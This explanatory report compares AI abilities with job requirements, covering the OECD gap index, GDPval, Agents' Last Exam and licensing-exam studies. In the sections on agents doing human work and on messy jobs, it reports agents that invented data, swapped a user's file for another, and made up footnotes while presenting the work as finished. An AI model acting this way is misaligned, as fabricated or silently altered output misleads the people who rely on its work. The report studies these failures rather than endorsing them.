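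In the simplest version of that comparison, the gap for one ability is the required level minus AI's level, or zero if AI already meets the requirement. With R for the required level and A for AI's level, the total over the nine abilities is

Gap = Σ max(0, R − A)

The OECD gives tentative levels for one part of a teacher's work, which is adapting lessons and materials to students' different needs and interests.

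| Ability | Level the task requires | AI, November 2024 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Social interaction | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Problem solving | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | | 7 |

Teachers must explain things clearly to students with different backgrounds, notice when someone is confused or upset, and work out why. AI falls furthest short of the job's requirements in social interaction. If AI moved up one level on each scale, the total gap would fall from 7 levels to 4. If it moved up two levels in problem solving alone, the total gap would fall to 5, and AI would meet the problem-solving requirement.

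This calculation treats the required level as a standard to meet, unlike the index by Felten, Raj and Seamans. A job that needs more advanced language therefore has a larger gap and is less exposed, whereas it would be more exposed in the older index. The two measures disagree sharply about demanding office work.

### The results by occupation

*The OECD AI exposure measure*, a May 2026 OECD working paper, applies the idea to whole occupations. It reports an AI Capability Gap index, on which a lower value means current AI is closer to what the occupation requires. *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks but could there be an upside?*, a financial trade press article in Wealth Professional, gives the index values for the main groups among roughly 900 occupations.

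| Occupational group | Gap index |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 |
| Production | 2.0 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
| Sales | 2.6 |
| Legal | 5.8 |
| Educational instruction | 5.8 |
| Community and social service | 6.4 |

Billing clerks, file clerks and data entry keyers score at or near zero. Lawyers, judges, psychiatrists, firefighters and chief executives are among the occupations furthest from current AI. Judges are near the bottom of this ranking but near the top of the 2021 exposure ranking. Both results can be right, because AI can be relevant to much of a judge's work, such as reading long documents, and still be far from able to replace judges.

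Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* calls the figure for office work a total, which suggests that the index adds up the gaps across the nine abilities. If it is a plain sum based on the 2024 ratings, the largest possible gap would be 23, since Level 5 in all nine abilities makes 45 and AI's levels add up to 22. Even the gap for community and social service work would then be only about a quarter of the maximum.

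The teaching example gives a gap of 7 from three abilities, more than the 5.8 for educational instruction as a whole. One likely reason is that the example describes one of the hardest things teachers do, while the group also includes less demanding jobs, such as teaching assistant. The final index may also use lower requirements than the tentative ones from 2025.

The OECD presents the index as a measure of potential exposure, not a prediction of job losses, which also depend on costs, regulation and what people want. For example, families might prefer a human teacher even if AI met every requirement. The OECD also examined what would happen if AI's cognitive abilities rose by one level. According to Wealth Professional, high exposure would then spread well beyond clerical work into computing, mathematics, business and finance, and parts of management and the life sciences.

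That scenario is no longer hypothetical for some abilities. As of May 2026, the OECD's only published AI ratings were from November 2024, and AI has since become much better at problem solving. The gaps for occupations such as programmer and financial analyst are therefore probably smaller than the main results suggest. The gap for clerical work would change little because it was already close to zero.

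### Are the steps between levels equal?

Subtracting one level from another makes sense only if the steps between levels are the same size, as degrees Celsius are. The levels of an AI capability scale are more like places in a race, because they put achievements in order without showing how far apart they are. The OECD says that the levels mark differences in kind as well as gradual improvements, which makes equal steps less likely.

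The assumed size of the steps between levels can change which jobs look most exposed, even if AI and the jobs stay the same. Suppose one job needs Level 5 in creativity, where AI is at Level 3, and another needs Level 3 in social interaction, problem solving and manipulation, where AI is at Level 2 in each. If AI meets all their other requirements and every step counts equally, the first job's total gap is 2 and the second's is 3, so the first looks more exposed. If the step from Level 4 to Level 5 is instead four times as large as the others, the first job's gap becomes 5 and the second job looks more exposed.

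The steps differ from scale to scale. Language models sometimes invent facts, and the OECD notes that its experts placed the solution to this problem at different levels on different scales. It comes at Level 5 on the scale for knowledge, learning and memory. The language scale also places the related skill of critical thinking at Level 5, but the metacognition scale places AI's ability to evaluate its own knowledge critically at Level 3. The same advance could therefore be the last step on one scale and a middle step on another.

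One possible remedy is to define each level by how many people could do its tasks, so that each step up cuts the number who succeed by the same proportion. The adult survey's levels are equally wide in points, but the last step is much harder for people than the one before it. In numeracy, about 45% of adults reach Level 3 or above, 14% reach Level 4 and 1.7% reach Level 5. About one in three of those who reach Level 3 also reaches Level 4, but only about one in eight of those who reach Level 4 also reaches Level 5.

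Hernández-Orallo and colleagues are working on calibrating AI scales to the human population in this way. Their work builds on *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), by Lexin Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and others, which rates the demands of about 16,000 benchmark questions on 18 scales. A model's answers then show what level of demand it can handle on each scale, and researchers use these levels to predict its results on new questions. This is a stronger test than expert agreement, because the predictions can turn out wrong.

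Population scales have their own problem with tasks that nearly everyone can do. Tying shoelaces would sit at the very bottom because almost all adults can do it, but it is hard for a robot. The OECD's levels, which are based on difficulty for AI, would put it much higher. A population scale makes AI's results easier to understand but does not show which human tasks will be hard for AI.

### Adding up unlike abilities

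A total gap also lets a small gap in one ability offset a large gap in another. Suppose AI is two levels short of a roofer's manipulation requirement, and one level short of a copywriter's requirement in both language and creativity. Both jobs have a total gap of 2. The copywriter can still use AI to write a draft and improve it, but the roofer can't use a robot that places tiles badly. The project's 2022 scoring method had the same problem with a nursing robot that couldn't hold a patient.

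This matters most for the groups near the top of the exposure table. Production has a gap of 2.0 and food preparation and serving a gap of 2.5, so both seem much closer to automation than law. Many of these jobs need only modest levels of language, creativity and critical thinking, which AI already meets, so these skills add nothing to the total. If the remaining gap is mostly in handling objects and moving around, a robot may still be unable to do the main part of the work, so a cook with a gap of 2.5 could be harder to replace than an analyst with a gap of 4.

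A measure that used only the largest gap, which is 3 levels in social interaction for the teaching task, would catch this problem. However, it would ignore the other eight gaps, so a job where AI falls short on one scale could score the same as a job where it falls short on all nine. The full list of nine gaps is the most informative result, but it is harder to summarize. The OECD reports that some occupations are more exposed to language and reasoning systems and others to robots and machine vision, which a single total cannot show.

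Some abilities overlap. Reasoning affects the ratings for language, problem solving and metacognition, so an improvement in reasoning can close three gaps at once. The totals also depend on which abilities are included. Six of the nine are mainly cognitive or social, and three are mainly physical. Bortolaso (2025), in *OECD AI Capability Indicators Technical Report*, lists consciousness as a tenth indicator, and an index that required it would give very different totals. The OECD acknowledges that the abilities overlap and that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts.

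The finding that AI is closer to the requirements of clerical work than to those of social work still holds. The gaps, 0.8 and 6.4, are far enough apart that most reasonable ways of weighting the abilities would probably keep the order. The difference between gaps of 2.5 and 2.6 means very little, and comparisons between manual and office jobs need the separate gaps.

### Keeping the ratings current

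The National Center for O\*NET Development is considering AI indexes of its own, and Putka and colleagues wrote their 2026 review to advise it. They propose 16 indexes in four groups of four. One group covers what workers need to perform well, such as skills and knowledge. Another covers how well they carry out the tasks in their job. A third covers contextual performance, the psychologists' term for behaviour that helps a workplace run, such as supporting colleagues. The last covers performance in the job as a whole.

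With separate indexes, the Center could report that AI helps with an occupation's tasks but does little for the cooperation the job also needs, a difference that a single exposure score hides. Putka and colleagues found that most earlier studies linked AI to occupations in only one way, for example through tasks or through abilities, so they could not check one against the other. Putka and colleagues' plan includes testing whether the ratings are reliable and whether the indexes relate to each other and to other measures as expected.

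They also want the Center to depend as little as possible on data from outside government, because a company or university may stop updating it. The OECD's delay shows that a public organisation can also fall behind. Most jobs change slowly, so an index of job requirements can stay useful for years, but the AI ratings may need updating several times a year. If researchers keep the two separate and hold the required levels fixed, they can calculate new gaps within minutes of a new AI rating.

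To improve its ratings, the OECD planned monthly surveys of an expert panel from 2026, modelled on a panel of economists at the University of Chicago, to track abilities that public benchmarks miss. It also planned to hold a workshop in 2026 to identify levels on its scales that lack good tests, and to start developing new tests in 2027. Until those tests exist, a rating for creativity or social interaction will remain mostly an expert opinion about a general ability, and researchers who want to know whether AI can do a particular piece of work will have to test it on that work.

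## Testing AI on samples of real work

The most direct way to find out whether AI can do a piece of work is to give it the work and compare the result with a professional's. Researchers who do this use O\*NET to choose a representative sample of work. They do not need its ratings of how much reading or negotiating a job requires.

Work samples avoid the steps where the other methods are weakest. The OECD's panels had to imagine a system that nobody had built, and its gap index has to link AI to abilities and then abilities to jobs. If a finance manager prefers the AI's budget to a colleague's, it hardly matters whether the AI has numeracy as the adult survey defines it. A work sample also tests all the abilities a task needs together, so a system that understands the client perfectly but cannot produce the file gets no credit for understanding.

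The drawback of this method is that somebody has to find each task, complete it and mark the AI's attempt. This limits how many tasks researchers can test, so their conclusions about a whole occupation depend on how well those tasks represent it.

### Blind comparison with professionals

GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, is the best-known test of this kind. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues started from the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). Within each sector, they chose the mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay. They counted an occupation as mostly digital if at least 60% of its O\*NET tasks were digital, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. This left 44 occupations, whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year.

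People with an average of 14 years' experience in those occupations wrote the tasks. Each task has a request, usually with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design drawing. The writers drew on work from their own careers and matched each task to O\*NET's list so that the collection would cover each occupation broadly. On average, five reviewers then checked each task. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation, and a task takes a professional seven hours on average.

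OpenAI graded models on 220 of these tasks, five per occupation. A grader from the same occupation read the request and the reference files, then compared unlabelled deliverables from the professional and the model and decided which better fulfilled the request, or called a tie. Each comparison took more than an hour. Each model attempted each task three times and three graders judged each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. The score is the share of comparisons in which the grader judged the model's work at least as good as the professional's.

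Graders rated the work of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons, the highest share of any model tested. The share was 39.0% for GPT-5 and 12.5% for the older GPT-4o. Models lost most often because they had not fully followed the instructions, for example by leaving out a section or failing to supply the requested file.

The comparison was not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Human graders also agreed with each other only 71% of the time. Random disagreement pushes every score towards 50%, making weak models look somewhat better than they are and strong ones somewhat worse.

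OpenAI asked additional experts to review the tasks that GPT-5 had lost. They most often judged its work usable but weaker. They rated it bad or catastrophic in about 29% of cases, including about 3% rated catastrophic, and preferred it after all in 23%.

### What a win rate is worth

A professional who gives a task to AI still has to check the result, and has to do the work personally if the result is not good enough. If M is the model's time, R the time for the review, H the time the professional needs alone and w the model's win rate, the expected time is

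T = M + R + (1 − w)H

On the GDPval tasks, H averages 404 minutes and R averages 109. GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes and has a win rate of 0.39, so T is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. The professional saves about 44 minutes on nearly seven hours of work. The table gives the gains for four OpenAI models. A figure below 1 means that using the model makes the work slower or more expensive.

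| Model | Win rate | Speed gain, ignoring quality | Speed gain with review and rework | Cost gain with review and rework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times | 0.90 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times | 1.13 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times | 1.18 times |

AI saves time only if the win rate w is greater than (M + R)/H, which is about 28% here. Above that point the gains grow quickly. Aigazine, a technology news site, reports win rates of 70.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 74.1% for GPT-5.2 Pro. If the other times stay the same, T falls to about 231 minutes at a win rate of 70.9%, and the professional works about 1.75 times as fast. Checking then takes almost half of the remaining time, so a faster model would save very little more time.

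The formula assumes that the reviewer notices every bad deliverable. It also leaves out the cost of rare but disastrous mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis, which can outweigh many small savings.

*How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, judged in February that Claude Opus 4.6 probably did even better. By October 2026, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methods page of the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, listed the company's own version of GDPval only as an additional test. The company's main index used three other tests of knowledge work.

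### Exams that a language model writes and marks

GDPval is expensive because experts write and grade everything. In *Self-Building Benchmarks* (November 2025), del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler tried using language models for both the writing and the grading. They began with 2,058 core O\*NET tasks from 123 occupations in business and finance, management, and computing and mathematics.

They first asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which tools and materials each task strictly needs. Only 225 tasks needed no tools such as a web browser or a program for running code. They then removed tasks that needed images or other material beyond text and data, along with those the model classified as impossible to do remotely or to test in a practical exam. That left 149 tasks, or 7%. The share was lowest in computing and mathematics, at about 4%, since much of that work involves running code.

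For each task, the model then wrote an exam in six steps. It described the exam's purpose, wrote instructions for the candidate, and made up materials such as a set of accounts. Next it fixed the exact format for answers, wrote an answer key, and wrote a short program to score submissions against the key. An exam counted as valid only if its answer key scored at least 99%, it made sense, and it did not rely on invented websites or missing pictures. Claude produced 123 valid exams, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 116, and OpenAI's o3 produced 24.

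Thirteen models took the exams. The researchers left GPT-3.5 Turbo out of the comparison between 2024 and 2025 models because about 89% of its submissions were invalid. The four other models from 2024 averaged 40.5%, and the eight from 2025 averaged 66.5%.

Roughly two-thirds of that rise came from handing in answers that the program could mark. An invalid submission scored zero, and about a third of submissions from the 2024 models were invalid, compared with 5% from the 2025 models. GPT-4o often explained how to do the exam instead of doing it. Among valid submissions alone, the average score works out at about 62% for the 2024 models and 70% for the 2025 models. A worker who hands in nothing usable has failed too, but the models' improvement at calculation and analysis was probably smaller than the overall rise in scores.

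The scores also depend heavily on which model wrote the exam. On the 13 tasks for which all three models produced valid exams, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 72% on Gemini's exams and 26% on o3's. A score of 66% therefore does not mean that AI can do 66% of the work, and nobody has measured how competent human workers would score on the exams.

Results for single tasks are even less reliable. Models averaged 98% on helping to develop an annual budget and 13% on calculating an online merchant's revenue and expenses. Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler suggest that models are better at discussing financial work than doing it. But models scored 81% on calculating an online merchant's subtotals, taxes and shipping costs, which also requires arithmetic, so some of the difference may come from the exams.

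The method's advantage is that researchers can write new exams cheaply whenever models improve. It would be much more useful if it allowed tools, which the 2025 exams did not, and included a sample of human candidates.

### How people and agents do the same work

A finished product does not show how someone made it, so Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, recorded 48 freelancers and four AI agent set-ups doing the same 16 tasks. An agent is a model that can take actions on a computer, such as running programs or clicking on a page. The tasks included checking attendance data, predicting stock prices, and designing a logo and a company web page. Three freelancers did each task with whatever software they liked while the researchers recorded their screens, keystrokes and mouse clicks.

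The freelancers mostly worked visually, moving between spreadsheets, design programs and browsers. The agents wrote code for nearly everything, even the design tasks. They finished at least 88% faster than the freelancers and cost at least 90% less, but their work was worse. Some invented data to produce a plausible result. Others could not read a file the user supplied and went looking for a different one.

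A test that judges only the finished product can miss invented figures, because a table of them looks the same as a table of real ones until someone checks it against the source. GDPval's graders have the reference files and can check the figures, but an employer who accepts the table because it looks right would not know they were invented.

The freelancers used AI tools in about a quarter of their activities. They worked 24% faster when AI helped them within their usual way of working, but 18% slower when they used it to automate the work, because they spent extra time checking and debugging. Checking also accounts for much of the cost in GDPval's formula.

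### Projects that took experts days or weeks

Two other tests take their tasks from projects that people have already done. The Remote Labor Index uses about 250 projects from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and most of them take hours or days. According to *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, experts judge whether the AI's product is acceptable as professional work. The index then reports an automation rate.

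A larger test, *Agents' Last Exam*, comes from the University of California, Berkeley. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) grouped O\*NET's computer-based occupations into 55 fields and asked more than 250 experts to contribute projects that had taken them days or weeks. The test has 1,490 tasks, including one to make a video in which a running cheetah joins a race filmed elsewhere. This involves tracking the animal, cutting it out frame by frame and matching the colours.

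Programs do most of the marking by comparing the agent's files with a hidden reference. On many tasks, the agent must also meet a condition before it gets any points. For example, if the agent plans a path for a cutting machine and the tool would collide with something, it scores zero, however smooth the finished surface would be. Only tasks with full marks count towards the pass rate.

The best overall result was 24.0%, from GPT-5.5 running in Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents. The table gives its results on three groups of public tasks.

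| Group of tasks | Number of tasks | Full marks | Average score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7% |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Last-Exam (hardest) | 38 | 0.0% | 11.2% |

No set-up passed more than one of the 38 hardest tasks, and the average pass rate on them was below 1%. The College Fix's news report *‘Far from human level’* gave the average as 2.6%, but that was the best single result, one task out of 38.

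The researchers sorted the failures of one agent, Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's Claude Code, and found that about three-quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. About a third of the public tasks call mainly for graphical software, such as a program for three-dimensional design, but agents tended to write a quick script instead. Wang and colleagues saw agents do the same in their 16 tasks, often producing work that looked finished.

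Scores have risen since. In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Snorkel AI's public ranking, *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, with full marks on 45.9% of 122 tasks. Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 both had 43.4%. The 24.0% came from a different set of tasks, so the two figures do not measure progress precisely. The ranking also uses public tasks, which developers can study, while the researchers keep most of the collection private to guard against this.

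Gemini 4 Carbon, the best agent, averaged 77.4% with partial credit but met every requirement on 45.9% of the tasks. That may be good enough for someone who wants a first draft, but the 45.9% is the relevant number for someone who wants to send the file straight to a client.

### Tidy tasks and messy jobs

By early 2026 models had matched professionals on GDPval, yet AI had changed the economy very little. In a February essay, Epoch AI attributes this gap to the tests. Benchmarks have to be quick to run and grade, so their tasks are well specified and have a clear end. Real jobs include vague requests, missing information and colleagues who want changes, so success on benchmarks may not carry over to them.

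The essay's writer gave AI tools three tasks from their job. Claude Code rebuilt an interactive web page for an economic model with more than 40 parameters, but many of its predictions were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 drafted a newsletter article, but after about 40 comments over two rounds, the writer would still have preferred to start again. The third task was copying a finished article from Google Docs to the group's newsletter and website, which takes the writer about two hours. OpenAI's browser agent moved the main text but made up the footnotes.

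This is one person's judgment of three deliberately difficult tasks, with 30 to 60 minutes of effort on each. Some of it is also out of date. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for a model released in September 2026, reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of long computer tasks, so AI may now be able to copy the article.

OpenAI's own data support part of the objection. In one experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the GDPval requests to 42% of their original length by removing details such as where to find figures in the reference files. GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what was missing. Its win rate on the full requests therefore depends partly on the details the request writers supplied.

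Slow economic effects are weaker evidence that GDPval mismeasures ability, because they would be expected even if it measured ability perfectly. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread because firms and regulations had to change first.

Better evidence came in November 2026, when Epoch AI tested six models on work from its own staff. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Staff graded the results by hand, giving Claude Fable 5.2 an average of 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The 17-point gap suggests that the benchmarks miss something that matters for this work.

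The models reused existing ideas, stayed with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. However, two Claude models reached a contractor's level when analysing a data centre. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, so tests marked by a model may be unreliable.

The result shows that current models can beat a professional's work in a blind comparison and still produce work that a demanding employer would not use without changes. It does not mean that they fail at everything office workers do, because Epoch AI is a small research group with high standards, and many offices would accept work that it would send back.

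Others object to using O\*NET to decide what to sample. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, expect most of AI's early revenue to come from a few fields where the strongest models pay for themselves. Their test, on which the best model scored 12%, covers areas such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance, and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. That selection suits someone who wants to follow the strongest models, but a labour ministry also needs to know about insurance clerks, so a sample drawn from the whole economy would serve it better.

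### Work that the samples leave out

All these tests cover only work done on a computer. GDPval has no manual tasks, and Agents' Last Exam leaves out sectors whose main work is not digital, so electricians, cooks and most nurses are missing from both. Even the occupations in GDPval can have up to 40% of their weighted tasks away from a computer. The method could also use samples of physical work, but they would be as hard to arrange as the perm task in the OECD's exam pilot.

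GDPval also excludes tasks that depend on communication between people, private data or knowledge that workers have never written down. A test can include a project manager's written plan, but not the week the manager spends persuading two departments to accept it, even though that persuasion may determine whether the plan works.

Long-term responsibility is the hardest part of work to sample. A test begins with a complete request and ends when the agent hands over a file, usually after a few hours. But an accountant who signs a set of accounts may have to defend them to a tax inspector a year later, and an electrician remains responsible for the wiring long after being paid. Such a short test cannot show whether an AI is ready for that responsibility.

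## Whether an exam score means the same for an AI as for a person

An exam tests a few skills, and people who have those skills usually have many others. An electrician who passes the written licensing exam, for example, has also spent years working under supervision.

The three ways of using human instruments to assess AI differ in how much they assume that a model with a given score also has the other skills a person with that score would have. Giving AI the Survey of Adult Skills relies heavily on this assumption, because without it the finding that AI could outperform 90% of adults in literacy would apply only to 57 questions. The OECD's capability scales rely on it within each ability, since an AI at Level 3 in language is supposed to handle Level 3 language in any job. Work samples such as GDPval rely on it least because they measure the work itself, but they still use 30 tasks to represent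 a whole occupation.

### Measurement invariance

Part of this assumption has a formal definition. A test has measurement invariance if test takers with the same ability have the same chance of each result, whichever group they belong to. With X for the answers, θ for ability and g for the group, the condition is

P(X | θ, g) = P(X | θ)

In item response theory, measurement invariance means that each question has the same difficulty b and discrimination a in every group. A reading question about cricket would break this condition if it were harder for Americans than for equally good readers from India.

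Suppose an exam has questions on regulations and questions on diagrams, all with a discrimination of 1. For people, both kinds have a difficulty of 0, so a person of ability 0 answers half of each kind correctly. For a certain model, the regulation questions have a difficulty of −2 and the diagram questions have a difficulty of +2, so at ability 0 it answers 88% of the regulation questions and 12% of the diagram questions correctly.

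| Share of regulation questions in the exam | Person's score | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 27% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 50% | 73% |

The person and the model score the same on the balanced exam, although they have little in common. The person's score stays the same when the mix of questions changes, but the model's nearly triples from the first row to the last. No single number describes this model's ability, so the claim that it is "as good as the average candidate" depends as much on the exam's mix of questions as on the model.

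Measurement invariance only concerns the skills an exam tests. Employers also care about skills it leaves out, so the score must also predict other performance equally well for people and AI models. An exam can have perfect measurement invariance and still fail this second condition. Suppose 90 of every 100 apprentices who score 80% on a written electrical exam can also find a fault in a dead circuit within an hour. Those apprentices learned the regulations and fault-finding in the same training. A model that scores 80% might find the fault nine times in ten or never, and its exam score is not enough to tell which.

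Models can be uneven in ways that would be very strange in a person. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, correctly answered 71% of questions from the US medical licensing exam but only 23% of mathematics questions from the SAT, which American teenagers take to apply to college. Few medical students who did that well on the licensing exam would do so badly on SAT mathematics.

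### Results on vocational and licensing exams

Researchers have tested models on many exams that people need for a job, and four studies report the official pass marks. *LLMzSzŁ* (Jassem, Ciesiółka and colleagues, 2025) uses almost 19,000 closed questions from Polish school and vocational exams. *From KMMLU-REDUX to PRO* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses exams for 100 Korean technical qualifications and 14 professional licences. *Can AI Master Construction Management (CM)?* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses 689 practice questions from the study guides for four American certificates. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (Hwang, Lee and Alam, 2026) uses 14 past US Nuclear Regulatory Commission exams for prospective reactor operators.

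| Exam | Pass mark | Model's result | What the model's test left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish vocational exams | 50% | Mistral Large averaged 63% | Open questions and questions with pictures |
| Korean professional licences | Usually 60% overall and 40% in each subject | Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 12 of 14 | Essays and some images |
| US construction management certificates | 70% for two of the four | Claude 3.7 averaged 83%, GPT-4o 82% | Experience on building sites |
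| US reactor operator fundamentals | 80%, with no rounding up | Gemma 4 passed 0 of 14 papers, or 8 of 14 after extra training and with a handbook | The plant-specific paper and the operating test |

Jassem and colleagues compare Mistral Large's 63% on the Polish exams with a human figure of 83%, but the 63% is an average score and the 83% is the share of candidates who passed by scoring at least 50%. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the model did worse than the candidates. The school exams do have average scores for people, although these include open questions that the models did not attempt. In biology, Mistral Large scored 77% and school leavers 36%. In mathematics for pupils of about 15, it scored 44% and the pupils 48%.

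Korean licensing exams require a minimum score in each subject, which greatly affects which models pass. OpenAI's o1 answered slightly more of the licensing questions correctly than Claude 3.7 Sonnet (78.1% against 77.7%), but passed only 10 exams. Three other models scored over 85% on the pharmacists' exam but failed it because they fell short in the subject on Korean law. No leading model passed the exams for judicial scriveners, who prepare legal documents, or for public accountants.

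The construction certificates are hard for people to earn, and only 34% of the 691 candidates for one of them passed in spring 2024. But Xiong and colleagues caution that nobody has shown that candidates with much higher scores do better on real projects than those who barely pass. If a higher score is little indication of better work even among people, a model that scores 83% is not necessarily a better construction manager than a person who scores 71%.

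The reactor study is the strictest of the four because it marks every paper separately, as the regulator did. The model, Gemma 4, has 31 billion parameters and runs on a single workstation. At first it answered 52% of the questions correctly. It reached 79.8% after further training on worked answers to 3,577 other exam questions and with software that looked up passages in official handbooks.

Passing 8 papers out of 14 is about what one would expect from a candidate exactly at the pass mark. Someone with an 80% chance of answering each question correctly gets at least 40 out of 50 about 58% of the time, or on roughly 8 papers in 14. To pass 19 papers in 20, a candidate would need to answer nearly nine in ten questions correctly. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the model comes close to the standard but does not meet it reliably.

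### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The best-known claim of this kind is about the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported, based on work by Daniel Martin Katz and colleagues, that the model had scored around the 90th percentile of human candidates. Its score of 298 out of 400 was above the pass mark in every state that used the exam.

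Eric Martínez, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, challenged GPT-4's reported bar exam percentile in a 2024 re-evaluation. The figure appeared to come from a comparison with people who sat the exam in February. Many of them were retaking it after failing in July, so they scored lower than candidates in general. Compared with a July group, GPT-4 was below the 69th percentile. Martínez estimated that it was at about the 62nd percentile among first-time candidates. Among those who passed, he put it at about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays.

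GPT-4 passed the exam with a score of 298 under either account. Comparing the model with a different group of people moved that score from the top tenth to the middle of the range. The weak essay result also suggests that the multiple-choice questions made the model look more capable than it is. Hwang and colleagues still cited the original top-tenth figure in 2026, despite the dispute.

Scores on many written exams have since risen so high that the exams barely distinguish between models. In Li and colleagues' study, 12 of 21 models answered more than 90% of the medical licensing questions correctly, and the best reached 97%. The strongest models of late 2026 are more capable than any of these and should comfortably pass most text-based licensing papers. The Korean law and accountancy exams would be a more interesting test, since the leading models of early 2025 failed them.

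### Are the same questions hard for people and models?

If an exam had measurement invariance, its questions would have the same order of difficulty for people and AI models. Li and colleagues tested this for school, language and medical questions. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) looked at how confident models were in the right answer. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) combined 890 published results on a different task, marking children's short written answers. All three studies compare difficulty for humans and models but define it differently.

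| Study | Hard for people | Hard for models | Relation found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Säuberli and colleagues | Few students choose the right answer | The model gives the right answer a low probability | Weak overall, and sometimes negative |
| Li and colleagues | Students did badly in field tests | Few of 21 models answer correctly | Correlation of 0.13 to 0.39 |
| Hardy | Human markers disagree about the score | The model's marks differ from the human marks | None detected |

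Säuberli and colleagues gave 18 openly available models about 1,050 multiple-choice questions from US school tests and Cambridge English exams. They measured the probability each model assigned to A, B, C and D, rather than recording only its chosen answer. They put the options in four different orders and averaged the results, because the order affects what models choose. Large models were far more certain than a group of students, so the researchers adjusted each model's confidence to match the students' answers as closely as possible.

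Even with this help, the match was poor. It was best for Cambridge questions at the lowest of four levels, where the correlation between a model's confidence and the share of students who answered correctly was 0.32 to 0.56. On some history questions for nine- and ten-year-olds, models were more confident when the question was harder for children. The models also did not reproduce the students' mistakes, and were often very unlikely to choose a wrong option that many students chose.

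Li and colleagues treated their 21 models as a class of students and estimated each question's difficulty from how many models got it right. They used a simple version of item response theory that assumes all questions separate strong from weak test-takers equally well. They then ranked the questions by difficulty for models and for people. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.13 for the medical questions, about 0.3 for the two reading tests and 0.39 for SAT mathematics, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones.

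The low medical correlation is hard to interpret because three-quarters of the medical questions were each answered correctly by at least 90% of the models. These questions are all about equally easy for models, so their ranking is mostly noise, and the correlation would be low even if models and people found the remaining questions hard for the same reasons. A clearer finding is that, among the third of medical questions people found hardest, 70% were answered correctly by at least 90% of the models, compared with 32% for SAT mathematics.

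The models found many questions easy that people found hard, but the reverse was almost never true, at least on text exams. Li and colleagues took the third of questions that people found easiest and counted those that more than half the models got wrong. There were none in medicine and 1.3% in mathematics. The OECD's experts, however, had expected AI to struggle to count partly hidden bottles in a picture, which adults can do easily.

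The models were also bad at judging how hard students would find a question. When Li and colleagues showed them each question with its answer, the average correlation between the models' difficulty estimates and the students' results was 0.28. GPT-5 did worse than the older GPT-4.1. Asking a model to imagine being a weak student usually changed its own accuracy by less than one percentage point. Test developers will still need pilot groups of students, which some had hoped to replace with models.

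Hardy's 890 results each measure how closely a model's marks agreed with human marks, and all come from the same ten exam questions. Hardy used the agreement between human markers as a sign of how hard each question was to mark. The estimated effect of this agreement on the models' accuracy was 0.00, with a range of uncertainty from −0.27 to 0.28. With only ten questions, Hardy could easily have missed a modest relation. The models marked answers about reading passages less reliably than answers about science, which suggests that what the child wrote about matters more than how much human markers disagree.

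This marking result does not show how hard the questions were for the children, so it can't confirm the other two studies. Both of those studies found that models resemble one another more than they resemble people. That is strong evidence against measurement invariance on these tests, but it does not show the cause.

### Why a model's score can mislead

A model may have seen the exam questions during training, in which case its score partly measures memory. Hong and colleagues searched a large public collection of web text for an older set of Korean exam questions, which its makers had collected from websites, and found matching passages for 1.9% of them. Models have probably seen a larger share, because AI companies don't publish all their training data and the method only finds text that is nearly identical. It would miss a forum post that explains the answer in different words.

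People also practise on past papers. The reactor exam took 40 of its 50 questions directly from a public question bank, and a human candidate could have studied them all. Before training the model, Hwang and colleagues removed every bank question that matched their test papers. Five more questions on each paper were altered versions of bank questions, and the originals may still have helped the model.

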